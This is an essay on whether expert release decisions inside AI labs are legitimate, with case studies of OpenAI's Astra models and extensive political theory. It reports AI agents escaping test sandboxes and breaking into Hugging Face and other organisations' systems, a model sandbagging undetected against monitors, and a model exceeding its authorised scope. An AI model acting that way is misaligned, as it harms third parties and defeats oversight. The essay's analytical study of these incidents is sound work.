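# The legitimacy of expert safety decisions made inside AI laboratories

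## How release decisions are made inside AI laboratories

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. When it has a new model, its staff test whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could do serious damage without anyone asking it to. Its executives then decide whether to offer the model to the public, offer it with some features restricted, or withhold it. They decide separately, and usually earlier, whether employees may use the model internally. Most of the evidence for these decisions comes from the company's own tests.

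At least twelve developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when they appear. The frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a stated response, such as stronger security or a halt to training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares these frameworks and lists features they share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing and some form of internal and external oversight. When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Some developers also let outside evaluators, people or organisations they do not employ, test the models or examine the safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase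 of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four such evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### From the tests to the decision

Readers can trace an OpenAI release decision from start to finish using two of the company's documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out OpenAI's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

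Testing begins with automated evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. Staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. A low score can help rule out a capability, but OpenAI cautions that a high score does not establish that the model has it. Testers therefore also use slower methods, such as attempts by human experts to elicit the capability and resource-intensive evaluations by third parties. They treat the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more in the same model.

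Staff then compare the results with the thresholds. The highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also applies to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Test scores alone do not determine whether a model fits either description. OpenAI calls this decision a "holistic judgment", and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because staff could not rule out that it was.

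Neither High nor Critical, the threshold above it, forbids release, but both require safeguards. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at High. For a model at Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI staff report the measured capabilities and the planned safeguards separately, and send both reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework. Company leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's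 chair, and promised that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. When the company accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. Outside experts contribute if OpenAI asks them to.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, leadership can stop a release and the board can reverse leadership's decision, but the advisory group can do neither. Leadership can even decide without the group's participation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

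Stelling and colleagues also cover Anthropic, but they used a May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the roles may have changed. Under that version, staff sent their reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Those two then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before the company deployed a model. The study describes the board and the trust as receiving reports and having a say in changes to the policy, but it does not describe a veto over a particular release. The version of Google DeepMind's policy that they read referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether these bodies advise or oversee, or who could stop a launch.

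In the study, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the matter, to 100%, if its provision was exemplary, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance. A company that copied the best provision found on each governance criterion would have scored 75% on governance, so most of the missing provisions already exist in other companies' documents.

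The table gives the governance scores that Stelling and colleagues reported for the three companies.

| Provision in the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 version) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Function that challenges management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% |
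| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a protocol for go or no-go decisions, so most describe how a decision proceeds. Their scores were much lower for letting anyone contest the decision. Seven scored 10% or less for having a challenge function, and all twelve scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The standard a challenger would appeal to is also vague. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

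These scores rate documents, so a company with careful habits would score badly if its document was thin, and one that broke its promises would score well if they were well written. The raters recorded whether a provision exists but could not judge its quality, so OpenAI's 90% for its board committee does not show that the committee has ever overruled anyone. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

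In *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint from October 2026, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome, with accountability if they fail to use it. A right to warn, audit or recommend does not meet this definition. They want every developer to state publicly who inside the company can block a decision and who is accountable for approving it. They also ask who outside the company checks the decision, what those people can do when they disagree, and what happens when AI systems help to build new ones faster than anyone can check them.

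For Rosenbacke and colleagues, an adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. OpenAI's framework fails the first requirement because it gives "OpenAI Leadership" instead of a person's name. To fill such gaps, they propose recording every consequential decision, along with its owner and the objections colleagues raised beforehand. They would also place a separately funded supervisor inside each laboratory, with the authority to halt a short list of actions. Each developer would publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. For now, they ask only for publication. The supervisor's authority to halt actions would require a contract and, to last, a law.

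Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had full access throughout and saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

Nobody has tried the proposal as a whole. The argument relies largely on precedents, from bank supervisors to football referees, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that each analogy breaks down somewhere when applied to frontier AI. They also concede that people named as responsible for a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Three of the four authors disclose an interest, as they work on tools for reviewing decisions. These limitations don't affect the paper's questions, which a company could answer now without adopting any of the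 remedies.

### Two decisions from 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff found large advances in coding and cybersecurity in an unreleased model called Astra. The company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company announced the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

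The evidence for the Critical label was fairly concrete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, testers built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

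The case for release rested on the safeguards. On a set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for Sol. Automated classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch what gets through. OpenAI also built simulations from the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. But on the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

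Outsiders could therefore read about the threshold, the kinds of test, some results and at least one serious weakness. But neither September post gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent from it, or how much remaining risk leadership accepted. Outsiders also could not compare the safeguards with a full list fixed in advance because, as Stelling and colleagues had noted, OpenAI's framework detailed the security measures for models at High but not for models at Critical. The company appears to have decided much of what Critical required when it already had a Critical model. It published the fuller account of its testing in the system card at launch, after the decision had been made.

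OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company acknowledged holding the model back in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. Outsiders therefore know the outcome and, in outline, the reason, but they have no system card, because laboratories normally publish one when they launch a model.

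OpenAI had also praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope far more often than Sol did. Neither September post states how reliable a model has to be, so an outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the original or faced a stricter test. The withheld release does show that somebody at OpenAI can block a release and has done so. To satisfy Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company would also have to say who made that decision.

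Outsiders lack the evidence to judge decisions like these, because the company whose judgement is in question chooses what the public sees and keeps most of the raw test records and the advisory group's papers private. Most outsiders also lack the skill to judge the evidence. Even if OpenAI published everything, a legislator would still have to work out whether attacks on one browser engine and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and how much a score of zero in a staged test is worth, given that the same model can hide its abilities when instructed to. Few people outside the companies and a small circle of evaluators could answer these questions with any confidence.

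## What would make outsiders' acceptance legitimate

Outsiders who cannot judge the evidence for a release still have to decide whether to accept the company's judgement. Whether the decision is correct, whether people accept it, and whether they should accept it are separate questions. OpenAI may have been right to release Astra even if most people distrust the company, and people may trust a release that later ends badly. Even if the decision was correct, people may have been wrong to accept it, because the company may have reached it by luck or by a method that will fail next time.

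Political theorists discuss acceptance under the name of legitimacy. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens with the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. A decision-maker has descriptive legitimacy when people accept its authority. The sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy" in this sense. He held that every system of authority rests on a belief among the people who obey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), and he traced that belief to long tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in the rule of law.

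The political theorist David Beetham thought a power relationship is legitimate when people's own standards would justify it, not merely when they believe it is legitimate. Someone might use ChatGPT every day on the assumption that an independent body could have kept it off the market. At most laboratories, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. If the user thinks such a check is necessary, her own standards do not justify the company's power, even though she has accepted it all along.

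Normative legitimacy concerns what people ought to accept. It covers two things that are easily confused: a right to decide, and people having good reason to go along with a decision, whether or not they do. A weather forecaster gives farmers good reason to believe that it will rain, but has no right to tell them when to harvest. Likewise, OpenAI's staff might give everyone good reason to believe that Astra can break into a hardened browser, and still have no right to decide that everyone else should live with a model that can.

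### Relying on people who know more

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best-known account of when it makes sense to follow someone else's judgement. He called it the service conception, because an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. On this account, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have if you followed their directives than if you worked things out yourself. The directive then replaces your own weighing of those reasons, rather than becoming one more consideration in it.

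A regulator may have a duty to prevent serious cyberattacks but no staff able to test a frontier model. OpenAI's decision to release a model does not order her to do anything, so Raz's account has to be adjusted to cover a case where she lets the company's judgement that the model is safe enough replace her own. OpenAI is far more skilled at making that judgement. But Raz also held that an authority should act on the reasons that apply to the people who follow it, and OpenAI has reasons to release a model that the regulator does not share, such as revenue and its rivals' launches. If those reasons tipped a close decision, she would be relying on a skilled judgement that rested partly on reasons that do not apply to her. She could ask an outside evaluator instead of relying on OpenAI or her own guesswork.

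She also has to be able to tell whether the company deserves this reliance. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's theory for holding that people may follow an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. This condition may be a flaw in the theory, but meeting it is a practical problem for the regulator. OpenAI's slowness to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic counts against its competence at monitoring, while its disclosure that Astra could hide its abilities from testers counts in favour of its good faith. Beyond evidence like this, she depends on what the company chooses to show her.

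*Authority and Expertise* raises a further difficulty. An expert's authority makes up for a weakness in the person who follows the expert, such as unreliable judgement, so following is justified only if it does not reintroduce a very similar weakness. A regulator who cannot tell a good cybersecurity test from a bad one may also be unable to tell when a company is acting outside its competence, or which of two companies to believe when they disagree.

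Raz's account therefore gives outsiders a reason to rely on a company's findings in the fields where they have evidence of its skill and honesty. It is less convincing as an account of who has the right to decide. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A parliament can have the right to pass a law even if a committee of specialists would have written a better one.

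David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, makes the same point against rule by experts. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are. But he holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and qualified people can reasonably dispute who the experts are.

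In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing whether its models behave as intended, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. Someone with no training in the subject might reasonably defer to his estimate, though other specialists dispute figures of that kind. But expertise in estimating the risk does not by itself entitle Hubinger or his employer to decide whether humanity should take it.

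*Estlund on Epistocracy* contends that Estlund's argument does not block every case for expert rule. Estlund was also writing about the power to make people obey, and OpenAI forces nobody to obey it by putting a model on sale. His argument still supports a more modest claim about the laboratories, that a company does not establish its right to make a decision by showing that its tests are excellent.

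### Participation, results and procedure

Political scientists who study the European Union have long argued over where else a right to decide might come from, because EU citizens have only remote influence on many of its decisions. Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in the decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), he ties the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government "by the people" and "for the people". Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. She assesses that process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

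Results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, although they are the easiest thing for AI companies to appeal to, since millions of people find their products useful. If each release carried a hypothetical 2% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have about a four in five chance of completing ten releases without one. Its record would then look the same as that of a company that took no such risk. Outsiders could learn the difference from results only after the harm had happened.

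Participation is weak for a different reason. Scharpf recognised that "the people" have conflicting interests, and in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) he described how their input could still legitimate a decision, either through the widest possible agreement among the groups affected or through a majority vote. Releasing a model with strong cyber skills creates such a conflict. Security firms want the model to find flaws first, while a hospital that runs old software may prefer that nobody has it. A company can consult both groups, but consultation produces neither an agreement nor a majority. Some companies may not even consult. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve developers and, for one of them, found no evidence that it had asked the public what level of risk would be acceptable or sought regulators' views on the question.

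That leaves procedure, which a company can improve on its own. Astra's release does moderately well on transparency, given how much of its testing OpenAI published. It does badly on accountability, since OpenAI has not named the person who approved it, and on openness, since outside experts contribute only by invitation. Schmidt argues that a bad process undermines legitimacy even when the results are good, so these defects would matter even if Astra proved harmless. Even a good process has limits, because a company could use an orderly, well-documented procedure to apply a level of acceptable risk that it had chosen alone.

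### What citizens can decide without the expertise

Most people could not take part in the technical side of a release decision even if a company invited them. Thomas Christiano, in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), addresses this problem by proposing a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts find the means. An ordinary person is competent to think about what a society should value, but would need to become an economist and a sociologist to work out how best to achieve it.

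Under this division, the public might decide, through its representatives, how much risk of a disabling attack on hospitals to accept from a frontier model in return for better tools to defend them. Specialists would decide how to measure that risk, which tests to run and which safeguards reduce it enough. At present OpenAI does both jobs, from choosing the tests to accepting the remaining risk.

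Aims are hard to separate from means in practice because technical settings involve value judgments. A classifier that blocks more attackers will also block more of the honest researchers who look for flaws to fix them, and an engineer will usually choose the balance. Christiano's scheme therefore works only if experts notice such choices and return them to citizens, and if citizens can find out when experts have failed to do so.

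Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, thinks that relying heavily on experts damages democracy. She objects to "blind deference", which roughly means that people have to go along with others' decisions and have no way to check or influence whether those decisions rest on reasons they could accept. According to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, a review that covers her argument, she believes that a society that hands decisions to experts skips the work of justifying policies to the people who must comply with them, and that the views of the experts and the public then diverge. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), she treats the absence of blind deference as a minimal condition of self-government.

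Lafont's critics reply that she demands too much. Goodin argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020) that if avoiding blind deference requires everyone to fully endorse every law, it is impossible. He adds that people have many reasonable ways of taking account of others' judgement that fall between full endorsement and blind deference. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Christiano similarly objects that people disagree in good faith about values and that, in a society with a division of labour, most of them know little about politics. Lafont has since refined her position in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), which distinguishes political blind deference from the reflective and informational kinds. The distinction matters for technical subjects because nobody can avoid relying on others for most of what they know.

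Goodin is surely right that there is middle ground. A patient who takes a surgeon's advice can seek a second opinion, complain to a regulator or sue, so her deference is not blind even though she could not perform the operation herself. A citizen who accepted OpenAI's judgement of Astra in September 2026 could read and criticise the company's reasons, but she had no obvious way to get the decision reviewed or reversed. Lafont's charge is strongest on this lack of recourse, which a better-written system card would not fix.

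### The duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the most detailed account of what powerful organisations owe the people they affect. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. He argues that those who hold such power must use it for justified ends and in the right way, and must be entitled to use it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" questions, and argues that using power wisely answers only the first.

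He then argues for a publicity requirement. The people who authorise someone to hold power must be able to find out whether that person is using it properly, which requires explanations. They cannot hold anyone to a rule unless they can tell whether that person followed it. The powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, and a reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow them.

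To meet this requirement, citizens need to know which rules the decision-makers applied, what evidence they used, who made the decision, who authorised them to make it, and whether they treated like cases alike. They do not need an explanation of the model's inner mathematics. OpenAI's account of Astra has clear gaps. The company gave reasons for thinking the release safe enough, which Lazar calls a justification, but it said much less about how its leaders reached the decision. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it treated Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra alike.

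Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a full description of cyber safeguards would help people get around them. Lazar accepts that the need for secrecy can sometimes outweigh publicity, but he offers a way to still meet the duty to explain. Armed forces keep their methods from the enemy, but they should explain them in a secure setting to the elected representatives of the people they defend. An AI company could do the same with a committee of legislators.

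A harder objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that the lack of explanation is acceptable in medicine because trials show whether the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Release decisions meet these conditions only in part, since nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophe and the company earns money if it decides to release.

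Explaining a decision does not give a laboratory a mandate to make it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues this about the principles that Anthropic writes to govern how its Claude models behave. The paper holds that careful thought does not confer democratic authority. In its view, defending Anthropic on the grounds that somebody has to decide, and that the company is at least deciding thoughtfully, confuses transparency with legitimacy. The author wants public institutions to hold that authority and suggests, as one possibility, that citizens help draft the principles.

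Lazar reserves his strictest standards for power that people use to govern, which he defines as setting and enforcing an institution's norms. OpenAI does something close to this when it decides which requests its models refuse and who may use Astra's most advanced cyber features. Putting a model on the market looks more like ordinary business than governing.

### Whether a private company needs a mandate

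A company could use this difference to reject the whole discussion. Raz, Estlund and Scharpf had governments in mind, which can fine or imprison people who ignore them. OpenAI sells a product that people can choose not to use. Carmakers and publishers do not hold a vote before a launch. They obey the law, answer in court for the damage they do, and lose customers when they choose badly. If a legislature has not banned a product, elected representatives have in effect left the choice to the seller and the buyer, and anyone who demands a further say is claiming a power that voters never gave them.

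This is a serious argument, and philosophers have made related ones. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, arguing that they rest on weak grounds. Shops have also sold plainly hazardous products without asking the public. In the 1950s, for example, parents could buy their children a Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy laboratory with uranium in it (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*).

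The family that bought the kit bore most of the danger, whereas much of the danger from a frontier model falls on people who are not party to the sale. A hospital that never buys Astra can still face an attacker who has. Writing about digital services in general, Lazar argues that our consent carries doubtful moral weight when it burdens others, because we have no authority to accept those burdens for them. He adds that consent counts only where people have a reasonable alternative to giving it.

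Some of these dangers arise before there is a product to sell. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in. After OpenAI disclosed that incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations without permission. A company's right to sell a lawful product does not justify these intrusions, because they happened during testing and involved no sale.

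On its own, though, the reply from imposed risk would rule out too much. Drivers, brewers and chemical plants all expose strangers to risks they never accepted, and requiring everyone's agreement would make ordinary activities such as driving impossible. People mostly tolerate such risks because the likely harm is limited, the law sets a standard of care, and victims can get compensation. The reply is strong where those safeguards fail, as they do for the harms that OpenAI classes as severe, such as thousands of deaths. Courts cannot compensate people who have died, and few companies could afford to pay all the survivors. For a chatbot that gives poor tax advice, the safeguards mostly work, and the company's argument holds.

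The reply also doesn't entitle the public to vote on each release. People exposed to a grave risk have a claim to a limit set by somebody answerable to them. A legislature can set that limit by statute, and a company that stays within it then has the authority to make the remaining decisions. Refusing every release until such a law exists would also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. A statute binds only one country, though, and an attack may hit another country whose voters had no say in the law. Those voters have a complaint under the imposed-risk argument, but it isn't obvious where they could take it.

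Some supporters of private rule-making accept that these decisions are partly political. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the question of whether companies should make their most capable models openly available "a difficult matter of both technocracy and politics".

### Five conditions

When a release could gravely harm people who never agreed to the risk, outsiders who cannot check the decision themselves have good reason to accept it if five conditions hold.

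1. The people who made the judgement are competent in the field concerned. Skill at testing for cyberattacks is little evidence of skill at testing for biological weapons.
2. They acted in good faith, on reasons that the people at risk share, and did not let revenue or a rival's launch settle a doubtful case.
3. They gave their reasons in a form that others can challenge, including others who have the skill to find mistakes. Where publication would help attackers, they gave the reasons in confidence to representatives of the public.
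4. Somebody can correct an error in time to matter, by restricting or withdrawing the model, and outsiders can set that process going.
5. The choices of value, above all how much risk of grave harm is acceptable, rest on a mandate from a body answerable to the people who bear the risk. A company can work towards the other four conditions by its own efforts, but it cannot give itself this mandate.

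## How expert authority comes to be accepted

The five conditions concern when outsiders ought to accept a laboratory's judgement, but few people work through anything like them before deciding whom to believe. Sociologists of knowledge study how people actually decide, in settings from seventeenth-century physics to missile guidance. Their accounts concern descriptive legitimacy, and several fit AI laboratories well enough to suggest what to expect there.

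### How an arrangement comes to seem normal

Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), asked how an institution keeps the support of people who had no part in founding it. The founders remember why they set it up, but someone has to explain and justify it to their successors. Berger and Luckmann called this legitimation.

They described four levels of it, using kinship as an example. The most basic is vocabulary, because a child who learns that another child is a "cousin" also learns how to treat him. Proverbs and maxims come next. The third level is explicit theories, such as a detailed doctrine of what cousins owe each other, which specialists like the clan's elders look after. The highest is a picture of the whole world, such as a religion, in which the institution has its proper place.

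All four have counterparts in AI. Anyone who asks whether a model is "at Critical" has already adopted OpenAI's scale, and outside evaluators do this too. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it concluded, among other things, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The remark that somebody has to make these decisions is a maxim. Safety frameworks supply the theory, and company staff maintain it. The world picture is a view of history in which very powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, so careful companies should build it first.

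On Berger and Luckmann's account, regulators and journalists who learn the companies' terms before they hear any criticism would find the arrangement easier to accept. But a shared vocabulary is also convenient, and METR could use OpenAI's scale and still disagree about where a model belongs on it. Berger and Luckmann explain how institutions become familiar, whether they are good or bad.

### Who counts as an expert

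Thomas Gieryn's 1983 article on what he called boundary-work describes how scientists deal with rivals. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a physicist and lecturer to the Victorian public who competed with the clergy for authority and with engineers for credit and money. Tyndall described science as practical and open to test when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when competing with engineers. Gieryn concluded that scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on the rival. They do this to extend their authority, shut out competitors or keep outsiders from controlling their work.

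Laboratory staff in Tyndall's position would tell legislators who claim a say in safety that it is a technical matter, and tell academics who do the same that it is a practical craft learned only by working with the newest models. They could make both arguments because the field has no agreed boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that no consensus has emerged on what makes a research topic part of AI safety.

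AI safety's best-documented boundary dispute is with AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sort the two camps' responses into confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", which they investigate further.

Research output shows a similar division. Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The companies' research increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. If "safety" comes to mean what companies study, their staff become its leading experts almost by definition. But a count of papers cannot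 show that anyone intended this, and companies have an obvious reason to study testing before release because they have to decide what to release.

Gieryn described where people draw the line, whereas *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) asks where they should draw it. Sociologists had shown that people without formal qualifications can contribute to technical decisions, but had given no reason to exclude anyone. Collins and Evans re-examined Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills. Government scientists underestimated how long the contamination would last and largely ignored the farmers, who knew how their sheep grazed. Collins and Evans regard such farmers as experts without certificates, and stress that they belong to small specialist groups. A security engineer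 who has kept an old hospital's computers running would be this kind of expert on the effects of a cyberattack there.

They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work in depth with the people who do it. According to Physics World, managers and peer reviewers depend on interactional expertise when they make decisions outside their own training. A legislator's adviser could acquire it and question OpenAI's testers closely without being able to run a test. This would cost far less than building a second testing team.

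For highly specialised disputes, however, Collins and Evans think only the "core-set" can legitimately contribute to the scientific consensus. These are the people whose own research bears directly on the question, often a dozen scientists or half a dozen groups. On a question such as whether Astra can hide its abilities, much of the core-set works for the companies. The rule selects the people who know most, but it gives no protection when they share an employer or a financial interest.

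### Two studies of AI safety as a field

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study of how people concerned with AI safety came to share values and standards of evidence. They developed the work at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, and analysed online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

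The researchers concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They carried these ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. Donations sped this up, especially in 2022, when a fund associated with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX made large grants before the exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws two concerns from the study: that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members may come to think alike.

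The study is now best read as history, and even at the time the community was less uniform than it suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected.

Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal (2026) describe a looser arrangement in a more recent paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*. For one of the paper's three studies, they examined a selected sample of technical experiments to see how researchers make speculative dangers tangible. They found that researchers look for telltale behaviour, build small-scale versions of a danger, show that a failure can happen at least once, or put a model under stress. OpenAI's simulations of the Hugging Face break-in seem to be an example of small-scale versions.

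Researchers have mapped who writes papers with whom. An early version of the map covered 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were much more central to the network. The researchers chose the papers by hand from work that practitioners treat as important, so a broader selection might change these results. They also acknowledged that non-profit fellowships, which borrow mentors from universities, might make universities look more central than they are.

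The remaining study concerns job advertisements. Thieser and Eyal presented a version of it in March 2025, based on 168 postings from the careers site 80,000 Hours, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted candidates who combined qualities that are in tension, such as academic rigour and industry innovation, or independent thought and team collaboration.

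Thieser and colleagues think these tensions come from AI safety's position as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, non-profits and governments trade with one another, rather than from immaturity or deception. This position makes the field productive, but it leaves outsiders without a professional body to appeal to, whereas patients can appeal to a medical council. The people who connect these institutions have often moved between universities and companies, so their independence is the hardest to establish.

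### Convincing people who were not in the room

Few people can watch a frontier model being tested, and early experimental science had the same problem. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer studied how Robert Boyle persuaded people in the 1660s to accept results from his air pump, a costly machine that hardly anyone else owned. Boyle performed experiments before respectable witnesses. For everyone else he wrote long, detailed reports that included careful engravings and accounts of failed trials. These reports let readers picture the experiment as if they had been present, which Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing.

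A company that wants outsiders to believe its tests might be expected to write as Boyle did, in detail and with some candour about failure. OpenAI's admission that Astra could underperform without being detected made the rest of its account more credible, much as Boyle's failed trials did for his. But virtual witnessing has to stand in for a check that someone could carry out. Readers of a system card cannot build GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Boyle's readers could in principle build a pump, although few did, and pump owners argued about whose leaked.

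Thomas Hobbes objected that the witnesses to Robert Boyle's experiments were not the public, because Boyle's circle controlled who could attend. METR was in a similar position to those witnesses when it tested Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

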